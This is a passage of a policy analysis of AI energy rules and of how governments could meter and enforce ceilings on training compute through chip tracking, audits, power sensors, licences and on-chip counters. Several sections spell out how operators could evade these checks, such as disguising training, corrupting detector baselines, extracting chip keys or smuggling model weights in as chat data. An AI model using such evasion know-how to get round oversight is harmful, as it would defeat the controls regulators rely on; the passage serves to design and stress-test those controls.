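Suppose two sites have the same computers, which perform 5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. The first has an excellent PUE of 1.1 and runs a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters, which answers a question in 1,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, the answer takes 10^15 FLOP, or 2,000 joules in the computers and 2,200 for the whole building. The second site has a poor PUE of 1.6, but its model has a tenth as many parameters and answers equally well in 500 tokens. That takes 100 joules in the computers and 160 for the whole building. The site with the better PUE therefore uses almost fourteen times as much energy for the same result. Eliminating the first site's overhead would save 9% of its energy, while switching to the smaller model would save 95%.

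PUE can get worse when a site saves energy. A site with 10 megawatts of computing and 1.5 megawatts of overhead has a PUE of 1.15. Suppose half the overhead is constant and the other half varies with the computing load. If better software halves that load, the overhead falls only to about 1.1 megawatts. The site then uses 47% less electricity, but its PUE rises to about 1.23.

### Rules for buildings

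That saving could put a new German data centre in breach of the law. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act requires sites that opened in or after July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2, with looser limits for older ones. In June 2026 the government adopted a bill to relax the act. The table compares the act with the bill, using figures from a summary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, *Data centre update* (2026), and from the trade publication cloudmagazin (2026).

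| Requirement | Current act | Government's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Older sites, from July 2027 | PUE of 1.5 | PUE of 1.6 |
| Older sites, from July 2030 | PUE of 1.3 | PUE of 1.4 |
| Sites opening from July 2026 | PUE of 1.2 within two years | PUE of 1.2 within four years |
| All electricity from renewable sources | From 2027 | From 2030 |
| Smallest site covered | 300 kW of connected capacity | 500 kW of computing equipment |

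The German parliament first debated the bill on 24 September 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten*, 2026). The act also provides for fines, which the industry association Bitkom covers in its guide *Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren* (2024).

Operators object more to how the law measures PUE than to the limits themselves. The law averages PUE over a year of actual operation, but Gleiss Lutz notes that the customers who rent space in a data centre often decide which computers to install and how heavily to use them. An operator can therefore miss the limit because its customers used their computers too little. Earlier drafts included a test of the building's design, which would avoid this problem, but the government dropped it. At a committee hearing in October, a representative of the German Datacenter Association proposed another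 way to calculate PUE. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Unterschiedliche Bewertungen der Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) records that Julian Bothe of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned the committee that the bill would raise electricity use and emissions.

Germany's first public register of data centres suggests that the existing limits are achievable. According to *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org that opposes the bill, just over a third of the sites already meet the future PUE requirements, while another third are above 1.5. But of an estimated 1,000 sites required to report, only 319 did so by name and another 166 anonymously. Efficient sites had more reason to report, so the share of all sites that meet the requirements is probably lower.

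So far, the EU as a whole requires only disclosure. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy data since September 2024. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission proposed turning these reports into public labels, with separate grades from A to G for energy and water. Mondaq's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) says that a PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A and one above 1.9 earns a G. The classes in between appear in a March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026). On that scale, the German limit for new sites is a B, and the bill would relax the 2027 requirement for older sites from a D to an E.

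No site has to reach a minimum grade. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the scheme and can extend that period by another two. The first labels are due on 15 August 2027. The Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) notes that a review due by the end of 2028 may consider auditing the reported data, so the first grades will depend largely on what operators submit. The label would also leave out the efficiency of the computers themselves, so the wasteful site in the example above would get an A for energy. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised this omission in the draft.

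The Commission is consulting on possible binding EU standards until 14 December 2026 and plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) lists the PUE thresholds under discussion as 1.5 for existing sites by 2030 and, for new sites, 1.3 by design and 1.4 in operation. All are looser than the 1.2 that IO+ reports for new sites in the Netherlands. China also has minimum standards for new data centres, according to Mondaq.

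The EU's AI Act sets no maximum for the energy consumption of AI models, but its Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's consumption. A developer that does not know the figure may estimate it from the compute used.

### Measuring the energy of a task

A limit on energy per task would cover wasteful models that a PUE limit misses, but it requires a way to measure that energy. One method is to give each model the same set of prompts on the same chips, record the power draw, and divide the energy used by the number of prompts. Public comparisons such as AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY use this method on models that anyone can download. A developer can instead add up the energy its machines use while serving real customers and divide that by the number of requests. This counts the energy used by idle machines and cooling, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement,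 and two developers' figures may be hard to compare because their customers may ask for very different things.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites developers' figures of 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours for a typical chatbot query, and estimates that a 750-token exchange with a half-trillion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. At the 4 × 10^11 FLOP per joule used earlier for an H100, that exchange would use about 0.56 watt-hours. This is reasonably close to the developers' figures, given that their models may be smaller and their chips more efficient. None of these figures describes a long programming task, which can take hundreds of times as many tokens.

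The table shows how the choice of task and system boundary can reverse an efficiency ranking. In this invented comparison, the small model's chips use 0.05 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens and the large model's use 0.25. The small model often needs more tokens to reach an answer. Its operator also keeps more spare machines running, so the small model's total energy use is twice that of its chips, compared with 1.5 times for the large model.

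| Task | Tokens, small / large model | Chips only, small / large (Wh) | Everything, small / large (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 200 / 200 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.08 |
| Software repair | 6,000 / 1,400 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.60 / 0.53 |
| Hard maths problem | 10,000 / 1,500 | 0.50 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 0.56 |

The small model uses less energy on summaries but more on maths. On software repair, which model uses less depends on whether the measurement includes the spare machines and cooling. Wrong answers also raise the energy used per problem solved. If the small model solved only half of the maths problems, it would use 2 watt-hours for each one solved.

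The regulator would have to settle all of this before setting a legal limit, and developers would adapt to the rules it chose. Under a limit of 0.3 watt-hours per answer, for example, a developer could make the large model stop halfway through a maths problem until the user told it to continue, so that each half complied. A limit per correct solution would prevent that, but the regulator would need to grade the answers, which is hard for most of what people ask chatbots to do.

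### When efficiency raises total use

If the energy per task halves and people use the system three times as much, total energy rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). The rebound effect is the part of the growth in use that happens because each use has become cheaper. If use would have doubled anyway, only the rise from double to triple is rebound.

The size of the effect depends on how much the efficiency gain lowers the price. An H100 at the 2025 price given earlier costs about 71 cents an hour over five years. Electricity for the kilowatt it draws adds perhaps 8 cents an hour, or a tenth of the total. Suppose that use rises by about 1.5% for each 1% fall in price. Halving only the electricity would cut the total cost by 5% and increase use by about 8%, so total energy would still fall by 46%. But if a better model needs half as many chip-hours for each task, the whole cost halves, use rises about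 2.8-fold and total energy increases by about 41%. A PUE rule therefore risks little rebound, while a rule that forces models to become more efficient could increase total electricity use.

Bornstein and Bedi write that Google has cut emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, but that AI emissions have kept rising as more people use the technology. This does not show how much of the growth came from efficiency, since the products also improved and companies promoted them heavily. Efficiency rules would not limit total energy use even if efficiency gains did not increase use. The German government wants the country's computing capacity to grow from about 2 gigawatts to more than 4 by 2030. If average PUE fell from 1.5 to 1.2 over the same period, demand at full load would still rise from 3 gigawatts to 4.8. *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times,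 2026) cites a forecast that data centres in the EU will use 114 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 68 in 2024.

Under a fixed electricity limit, a lower PUE allows more computation, just as more efficient chips do. An efficiency rule can therefore increase the amount of computation an energy cap permits. For example, a site limited to 100 gigawatt-hours a year gets 25% more computation by lowering its PUE from 1.5 to 1.2.

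### A market in allowances

In a cap-and-trade system, a government limits total pollution or, here, energy use by issuing a limited number of allowances, each of which permits a certain amount. Trading then determines which companies use them. A company can sell allowances it doesn't need, and one that needs more than it holds has to buy them or pay a penalty.

Bornstein and Bedi propose such a system for AI inference. They want to reduce emissions and give small, efficient companies something to sell to the giants. Companies above a certain level of compute would receive free allowances each year and could trade them or save them for later. The allowances are free because the authors expect companies to move abroad if they have to buy them. Each company's allocation would be

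A = O × B × C

where O is the company's output, measured in FLOP, B is a benchmark for the energy each FLOP should take, and C is an adjustment that the government can use to reward clean power or punish past violations.

Suppose the benchmark is 60 gigawatt-hours per 10^26 FLOP and C is 1. A large company performs 10^27 FLOP a year and uses 70 gigawatt-hours for each 10^26, so it needs 700 gigawatt-hours and receives allowances for 600. A small company performs 10^26 FLOP a year using 50 gigawatt-hours and receives allowances for 60. The large company can buy the small company's spare 10, but it is still 90 short, so it has to become more efficient or cut its computing by about 13%.

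Whether this caps the total depends on which year's FLOP the government counts as output. If it uses the current year's, a company that doubles its computing doubles its allowances, and the industry can grow without limit. If it uses the previous year's and sets the benchmark at 90% of average energy per FLOP, it issues allowances for 10% less energy each year. If FLOP per joule rose 30% a year, companies could still perform 17% more FLOP each year on the smaller allocation. Bornstein and Bedi describe output under this kind of benchmark as uncapped, but also mention the EU carbon market's two-year rolling average as a possible basis. A government that wanted a firm total would have to set it separately and scale every company's allocation to fit.

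Measuring output in FLOP also discourages companies from using more efficient models. A company earns surplus allowances by running better chips, but a model that needs ten times as many FLOP for each answer counts as producing ten times the output. If the company switched to a model that needed fewer FLOP, its measured output would fall, and so would its next allocation. Basing allocations on completed tasks would fix this but would introduce all the measurement problems described above.

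### What sets the price

The paper's main result is a proof that companies use less compute under the scheme. In its model, a company chooses an amount of compute x to maximise −x^(−k) − ax. The first term is a penalty for poor performance, which shrinks as compute increases, and a is the cost of each FLOP. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If the company can sell unused allowances at a price b, it gives up b in sales for each FLOP it performs, and its best choice falls to x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and a = 0.01, in arbitrary units, a company would use 10 units of compute without the market and about 7.1 with an allowance price of 0.01.

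That formula does not include the allocation, so the whole reduction comes from the price, which the paper assumes rather than derives. If two identical companies have allowances of 10 each, at a price of 0.01 both want to sell 2.9 and neither wants to buy. The price then falls to zero and both go on using 10. With allowances of 7.1 each, the price would settle at 0.01, and with 5 each it would rise to 0.03. Allowances are therefore scarce only if their total is low enough, and the paper leaves that total open. Its finding that companies can end up better off has the same weakness, because it requires a buyer for their surplus. The model also leaves out customers, although a company mostly uses more inference because more people are using its product.

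The penalty matters as much as the total. Bornstein and Bedi want it to be harsh but give no figure. No company would pay more for an allowance than the fine for going without one, so a fine of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would work like a 10-cent tax on companies willing to pay it. To enforce the total, the law would also have to deduct a company's excess use from its next allocation.

### Taxes compared with allowances

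A tax fixes the price of computing and lets companies decide the amount. It needs no allocations, so companies have no baseline to inflate, but the government cannot know in advance how much computing they will cut. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to tax data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, but object that it would penalise sites that run on clean power and encourage companies to relocate.

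At that rate, a developer would owe about $3.6 million in tax on the 69 gigawatt-hours used by a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The run's chips and electricity would cost about $55 million at the hourly rates above, and a 7% increase would hardly stop a frontier developer. Doubling the cost of the run would take a tax of about 79 cents per kilowatt-hour, fifteen times the proposed rate. Hebous and Vernon-Lin designed their tax to reduce pollution, so its small effect on training costs doesn't mean it fails at its purpose.

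The paper also discusses a tax on the tokens that companies sell. This tax would not cover training unless the company sold the results. Unless the rate varied with the model, the tax would also be the same on a token from a small model as on one that took fifty times as much computation.

### Trading and the largest run

Trading suits carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whichever factory emits it. Training compute is different if the danger comes from the most capable model. Suppose ten companies each hold allowances for 10^26 FLOP of training. If one buys the other nine companies' allowances, it can do a single run of 10^27 FLOP, the level of Aguirre's proposed ceiling. The total stays the same, but the largest model can be trained with ten times as much compute. The richest developer has the most to gain from such a purchase, so the market would tend to move compute towards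 the run that a safety regulator most wants to prevent.

Bornstein and Bedi avoid this problem by exempting training, because they think a cap on all AI compute would be unrealistic and harm research. But the exemption creates another problem, because a company short of inference allowances could use its idle chips to train a larger model. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's plan reserves most of a company's compute for its customers.

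A government could combine tradable allowances for total compute with a ceiling on each run that could not be raised by buying more allowances. It would also have to limit how many allowances companies could save. A company that saved a fifth of its allowances every year for five years could use twice its annual allowance in the sixth. If the allowances covered training, it could use all its savings to train new models just as better methods made each FLOP more productive.

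## Metering and enforcement in known facilities

A ceiling on training works only if someone other than the developer can find out how much computation a run has used. Electricity bills can show that a site drew too little power for a forbidden run, but they can't show whether a busy site used its power for training or for answering customers. To tell the difference, inspectors have to track the chips from the factory to the data centre and then check what they do there. Most methods for doing this are still proposals or laboratory tests. Location tracking is the furthest along, and the US Congress may soon require it.

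### From the factory to the data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a chain of records that follows an AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility, a declared data centre that inspectors can check. The first records would come from TSMC, which also dominates the advanced packaging used for frontier AI chips, and from the three firms that make the chips' high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron).

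Inspectors could check one supplier's records against another's. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory and the memory makers report shipping 6 million stacks. If the packaging plant registers only 900,000 chips, it has to account for 600,000 stacks, enough for another 100,000 chips.

Each later owner would add to the record, and the authorities would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system. At the data centre, inspectors would count the chips, compare their identifiers with the register, and use cameras and guarded exits to make sure none left unrecorded. This would produce a list of who holds which chips and where. Thieves could still take chips in transit, and owners would have to declare any chips made before the register began.

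### Locating a chip from a distance

Between visits, a trusted server can send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in Shanghai, 3,800 kilometres away, though it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia. The owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The test is too imprecise to reveal an address, which protects some privacy.

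The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, identifies this key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracted it could send replies from a computer in an approved country while the chip ran elsewhere.

Nvidia already has a commercial system, Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the system as using server data and communication delays to assess where chips are. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring neoclouds outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) to install it, but has not disclosed any penalties. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also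 inspect sites after delivery and that the system covers more than 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The draft allows for site inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips.

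The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. In December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress still has to pass, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The bill is meant to stop chips from being smuggled to China. It would not limit the size of the training runs that chips in approved buildings could take part in.

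### Accounting for chip-hours

To enforce a ceiling, inspectors also need a record of what each chip did and when. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator declares its jobs and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At full rated speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the chip-hours to rule one out. If the ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would take almost four months of the entire site's capacity, so an operator could not hide one within a single month. A lower ceiling therefore requires much more thorough checking. Inspectors also have to carry unexplained hours forward from month to month, because an operator could spread a run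 over a year.

### Auditors and reruns

The simplest check is an auditor who works at the site, reads the job records and questions the staff. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

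Auditors can count chips and examine cables without seeing any code, but they usually need the code to judge whether a job is training. Developers and governments will resist sharing it. Scher and Thiergart think the code could in some circumstances be among a state's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Checking the code by hand also takes skilled engineers a long time, particularly if the developer has written it to mislead them. To limit what leaks, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests keeping detailed logs on site and opening them only after an incident, or giving them to regulators after a delay.

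Yonadav Shavit proposed a more systematic check in 2023. At random moments during training, the hardware would save a snapshot of a chip's memory and store its hash, a short code computed from the snapshot, so that altering the snapshot would change the code. The developer would later hand over the full snapshots, with the code and training data that explain how the model got from one to the next. An auditor could then rerun part of the training and check whether it produces the declared result.

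The auditor can rerun a random sample of segments instead of the whole run. If the developer has falsified 5% of its segments and any false segment would fail the check, rerunning 60 has a 95% chance of exposing at least one. But a rerun can confirm only work that the developer has declared, so inspectors still need to account for the remaining chip-hours. They also need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve between rival states.

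Some existing chips can sign a record of the software and data that an operator loads, which makes a false declaration harder. Petrie and Aarne think such records may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat them would be hard to hide. However, the records do not stop an operator from running other software, and they are probably not secure against a sophisticated attacker with physical access to the hardware.

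### Power and network measurements

A sensor outside the chip can provide evidence of what the chip is doing without exposing the code. One method is to train a classifier on examples of permitted and forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites two studies from the same year in which classifiers distinguished training from other work with 97% and 98% accuracy. However, detection fell to 43% against one disguise that a classifier had not been trained on.

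Kimpson tested an alternative that needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded the electric current drawn by one Nvidia H200 while it was idle or running inference, then had software flag any readings that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which he alternated training with inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

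These results are strong, but the model had only 168 million parameters, and nobody adjusted the disguises to defeat this particular detector. The reference recording is also easy to corrupt. When Kimpson added the equivalent of 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm level, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. It still flagged ordinary training, so a routine test of the alarm would not have exposed the problem. Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 that inspectors make the reference recordings on their own hardware. This would prevent the operator from tampering with the recordings, but they would have to be valid for the operator's chips too.

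Inspectors can also monitor the connection between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all traffic through this connection, so that inspectors could watch one place instead of thousands of chips. The method is meant to help establish what a cluster has done, but not whether the work was allowed.

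### Permitting inference but not training

Operators could modify existing data centres so that they remained useful for inference but not for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links within each pod but only a slow connection to anything outside. The slow connection could still carry the text that chatbots send and receive, but it would hinder training across pods, because chips that train a model together usually have to exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust the model's weights.

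A pod of 128 H100s at 40% of rated speed could process at most about 256,000 tokens a second, or roughly 1 megabyte of text a second, with a model of 10^11 parameters. A full set of gradients for the same model takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. A link of 1 megabyte a second would need 2.3 days to carry it. If a training run required 10,000 such exchanges, the transfers alone would take 63 years.

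Inspectors could enforce bandwidth limits with network equipment, cameras and site visits, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think the limits would need only minor changes to existing technology and may be one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon. But the limits would also block some permitted work, such as generating images and video.

Better training methods would weaken the restriction. The hundredfold reduction in communication that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite would cut those 63 years to about eight months. A pod can also train a model by itself. The pod in the example would reach 10^23 FLOP in 23 days and 10^24 in about seven and a half months, but would need more than six years to reach 10^25. Pods of this size are therefore much better suited to a ceiling of at least 10^25 FLOP than to MIRI's ceiling of 10^24.

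Manufacturers might eventually design chips that are efficient at inference but very inefficient at training. Scher and Thiergart caution that some of today's inference chips are not limited enough for this purpose.

### Licences that expire

A government could instead use offline licensing, in which a regulator issues a chip a digitally signed licence to run for a set period or amount of compute. The chip's firmware, its low-level control code, checks the signature and blocks further work when the licence runs out. The regulator renews the licence if the operator provides evidence that it followed the rules. An inspector can deliver the renewal on a storage device, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

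A licence limits how long a violation can last, but a long licence still allows a lot of computation. At 40% of rated speed, 1,000 H100s with three-month licences could perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP before the licences expired. With weekly licences, the figure would be 2.4 × 10^23. Shorter licences create more work for operators and more chances that a missed delivery will stop lawful computing.

Petrie and Aarne think that a firmware update might add licensing to existing chips, though this would probably need substantial help from the chip designers. Attackers have defeated similar protections on other devices by disturbing the voltage just as the device checks a signature. If the licence counts computing cycles instead of time, an operator could leave chips idle to save up their allowance for a large run.

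Whoever issues the licences could use them to shut down a rival's economy. Petrie and Aarne's main safeguard is to require several parties, for example three governments out of five, to approve changes to the rules, so that no single government could change them alone. But if renewals also needed several approvals, for example four signatures out of five, any two governments could stop the chips by refusing to sign. It would be safer to require many signatures for a new rule but few for a renewal under existing rules.

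Chips could also have a permanent fallback that lets them run at reduced speed without a licence. This would prevent a complete shutdown, but no one could fix a security flaw in the fallback without the owner's cooperation.

### Processors that count operations

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a small second computer, called the guarantee processor. This processor would monitor the data going into and out of the chip and could block work that broke a rule. It could also certify that a developer had trained a model with less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or the model's design.

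To keep a total across chips, each processor in Petrie and Aarne's design keeps a log that lists every chip whose work could have influenced its data, along with the FLOP that chip had performed. The count works as follows:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor creates a new identifier and sets the count to zero.
2. As the chip works, the processor adds up its FLOP. It could get the figure from the chip's built-in counters, the code the chip runs, or its power use.
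3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
5. The sum of the entries is the total that could have contributed to the result. When this reaches the ceiling, the processors stop the run.

Logging each chip's work separately prevents double counting. Suppose the limit is 10 units of work. Chip A does 6 units and sends its results to chip B, which does 3 more and sends the results back. If the chips passed on only a running total, B would report 9, A would add that to its own 6, and the count of 15 would wrongly stop the run. Separate entries of 6 for A and 3 for B give the correct total of 9.

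The log is small enough to travel with the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that entries for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes. By contrast, a full record of the operations on 100,000 chips would grow by about a gigabyte every second.

The count can be too high, because if a chip served customers for a month and then joined a training run, the count would include the whole month's FLOP unless the operator had first switched the chip off and on. It can also be too low, because the log may miss work on chips that never send their results, such as failed attempts to generate training data.

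### Data from outside the cluster

If the chips can load outside data, a developer can cheat the counter. The developer could stop a run just below the ceiling, copy out the partly trained model, restart the chips with their counts at zero and load the model back in as if it were ordinary data. Exported results could carry a signed copy of the log, but a developer trying to cheat would remove it. The processors therefore have to treat any data without a signed log as a possible product of earlier computation.

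Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to handle this. An auditor could sample the data, confirm that people had produced it and sign its hash, which the processors would recognise. Or the processors could accept only data that an auditor had registered some months earlier. If each run could use 10^26 FLOP and the delay was three months, they calculate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by linking runs.

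Neither method suits a chatbot, because its users expect immediate answers to text that no auditor has seen. The design would therefore let in small amounts of unexplained data and keep a running total. But a service that receives a million 1,000-token prompts a day takes in about 4 gigabytes. In 50 days this adds up to 200 gigabytes, the size of a half-trained model with 10^11 parameters. An allowance big enough for a popular chatbot could let in an entire model disguised as conversation, unless the operator kept its chips for customers separate from those for training.

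### Protecting the counter

The count is only as reliable as the enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough if they visit regularly and can respond in time. A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the chip's secret keys or destroys the chip, for instance by discharging capacitors into it. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at an unknown cost per chip. The enclosure must also release as much as 1,200 watts of heat. Putting many chips in one enclosure would make installation easier, but an attacker who opened it would gain access to all of them.

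A self-destruct mechanism could be used as a weapon. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and the destruction circuit separate from the guarantee processor, so that no one could trigger them remotely. They would also publish the processor's design to guard against secret surveillance or hidden controls. Petrie and Aarne add that outside experts could scan randomly chosen chips to check that they matched the published design. A system could also use processors from three manufacturers and act only when at least two gave the same result.

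### Which measures could work now

The table gives estimates of how long the main measures would take, counted from the start of serious work on them.

| Measure | Hardware needed | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking identifiers | Existing chips | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and exits | Existing chips | Under two years (Scher and Thiergart) |
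| Location checks by response time | Chips with well-protected keys | Two to four years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Guarantee processors added to existing chips | A new network card or other added part, and an enclosure | Two to four years if they are easy to integrate (Petrie and Aarne) |
| Guarantee processors built into new chips | New chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier (Petrie and Aarne) |

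The first estimate for guarantee processors assumes a dedicated project costing $10 million to $100 million. The second allows one to four years to change leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become obsolete for frontier work. Nvidia's location system suggests that two to four years was not too optimistic for a basic version of that measure. However, the company has been tracking customers' chips for commercial and export purposes, which is easier than policing a hostile state.

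Progress on counting operations has been slower. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists on-chip FLOP meters, proof-of-training methods and hardware off-switches as needing research. A government enforcing a ceiling today would have to rely on inspectors, declared records and restricted networks. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows that the 2025 reports by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues at Oxford both combine inspectors and cameras with off-chip sensors and on-chip mechanisms, but only the plan by Baker and colleagues includes reruns.

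### Responding to a violation

Inspectors should normally ask questions about an alarm before any shutdown. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if 20,000 chips each had that rate, inspectors would receive about 2,300 false alarms an hour. They would need to combine the signals from many chips and compare them with the declared jobs before deciding which alarms to investigate. They could then ask the operator for an explanation and rerun the suspicious work.

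If doubts remained, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator power off the chips concerned while inspectors continuously verify that they stay off. Al Ramiah and colleagues list fines and the seizure of illicit chips among the penalties. A regulator could also refuse to renew the chips' licences, though the chips would keep working until their current licences expired.

The last resort is to cut power to the whole building, which requires no special chips. Much of Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence comes from this option, because it would work even if every other check failed. They assess only whether it is technically possible. A shutdown would also stop any hospital or business that relied on the site, so a government might hesitate to order one on ambiguous evidence. Separating training from essential services in advance would make the threat of a shutdown more credible.

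## Finding chips outside the monitoring system

Inspections, reruns and shutdowns work only on chips whose location the inspectors know. A developer could avoid all three by using unmonitored compute, meaning chips outside any inspection system. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips compliant, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the limit falls. The eight proposals they compared focus more on controlling known facilities than on finding undeclared chips.

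A lower ceiling makes hidden chips harder to find. A violation takes fewer chips, so inspectors have to look for smaller sites, which give off weaker signs and are similar to far more of the ordinary buildings around them. Known chips are no harder to watch, because inspectors can monitor each one individually and can cut the building's power if all else fails. New chips come from so few factories that governments could halt production as a last resort, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips will remain infeasible in the coming years.

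The analysis covers specialised AI chips, not gaming cards or ordinary processors. A government could also defeat enforcement by refusing to admit inspectors, well before the technology reached its limits.

### Unlocated chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's public data to show how much is known about existing chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, and had identified the facilities that held about 3 million, or 15% of the total. The unit seems to be H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5% of the total.

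That left about 17 million unlocated, but most of them are probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch AI had not yet studied. Epoch AI's data-centre database relies on public sources and concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States. Its *Methodology* put the database's coverage at 46% of global AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

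Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates which companies own the world's chips, but doesn't identify the buildings that house them or their users. According to the *Methodology* for these estimates, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own around 60% of all Nvidia compute. A government with the necessary legal powers could order these companies to list their sites.

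Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Smaller cloud companies may hold most of the Nvidia compute in this last group, alongside firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. Some chips were probably still in transit, because Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, well before anyone installs them.

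Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weak because Epoch AI divided up sales using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and investment figures, rather than tracking individual chips. In April 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated the unlisted owners' holdings by around 1 million H100-equivalents, which is about the size of the bound itself. Even if a company is known to own a million chips, some of them could be in undeclared buildings.

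### Satellites and electricity data

AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. Epoch AI looks for this equipment, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It can estimate the power of the computers inside from the number and size of the cooling fans. Where it had another figure for comparison, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure.

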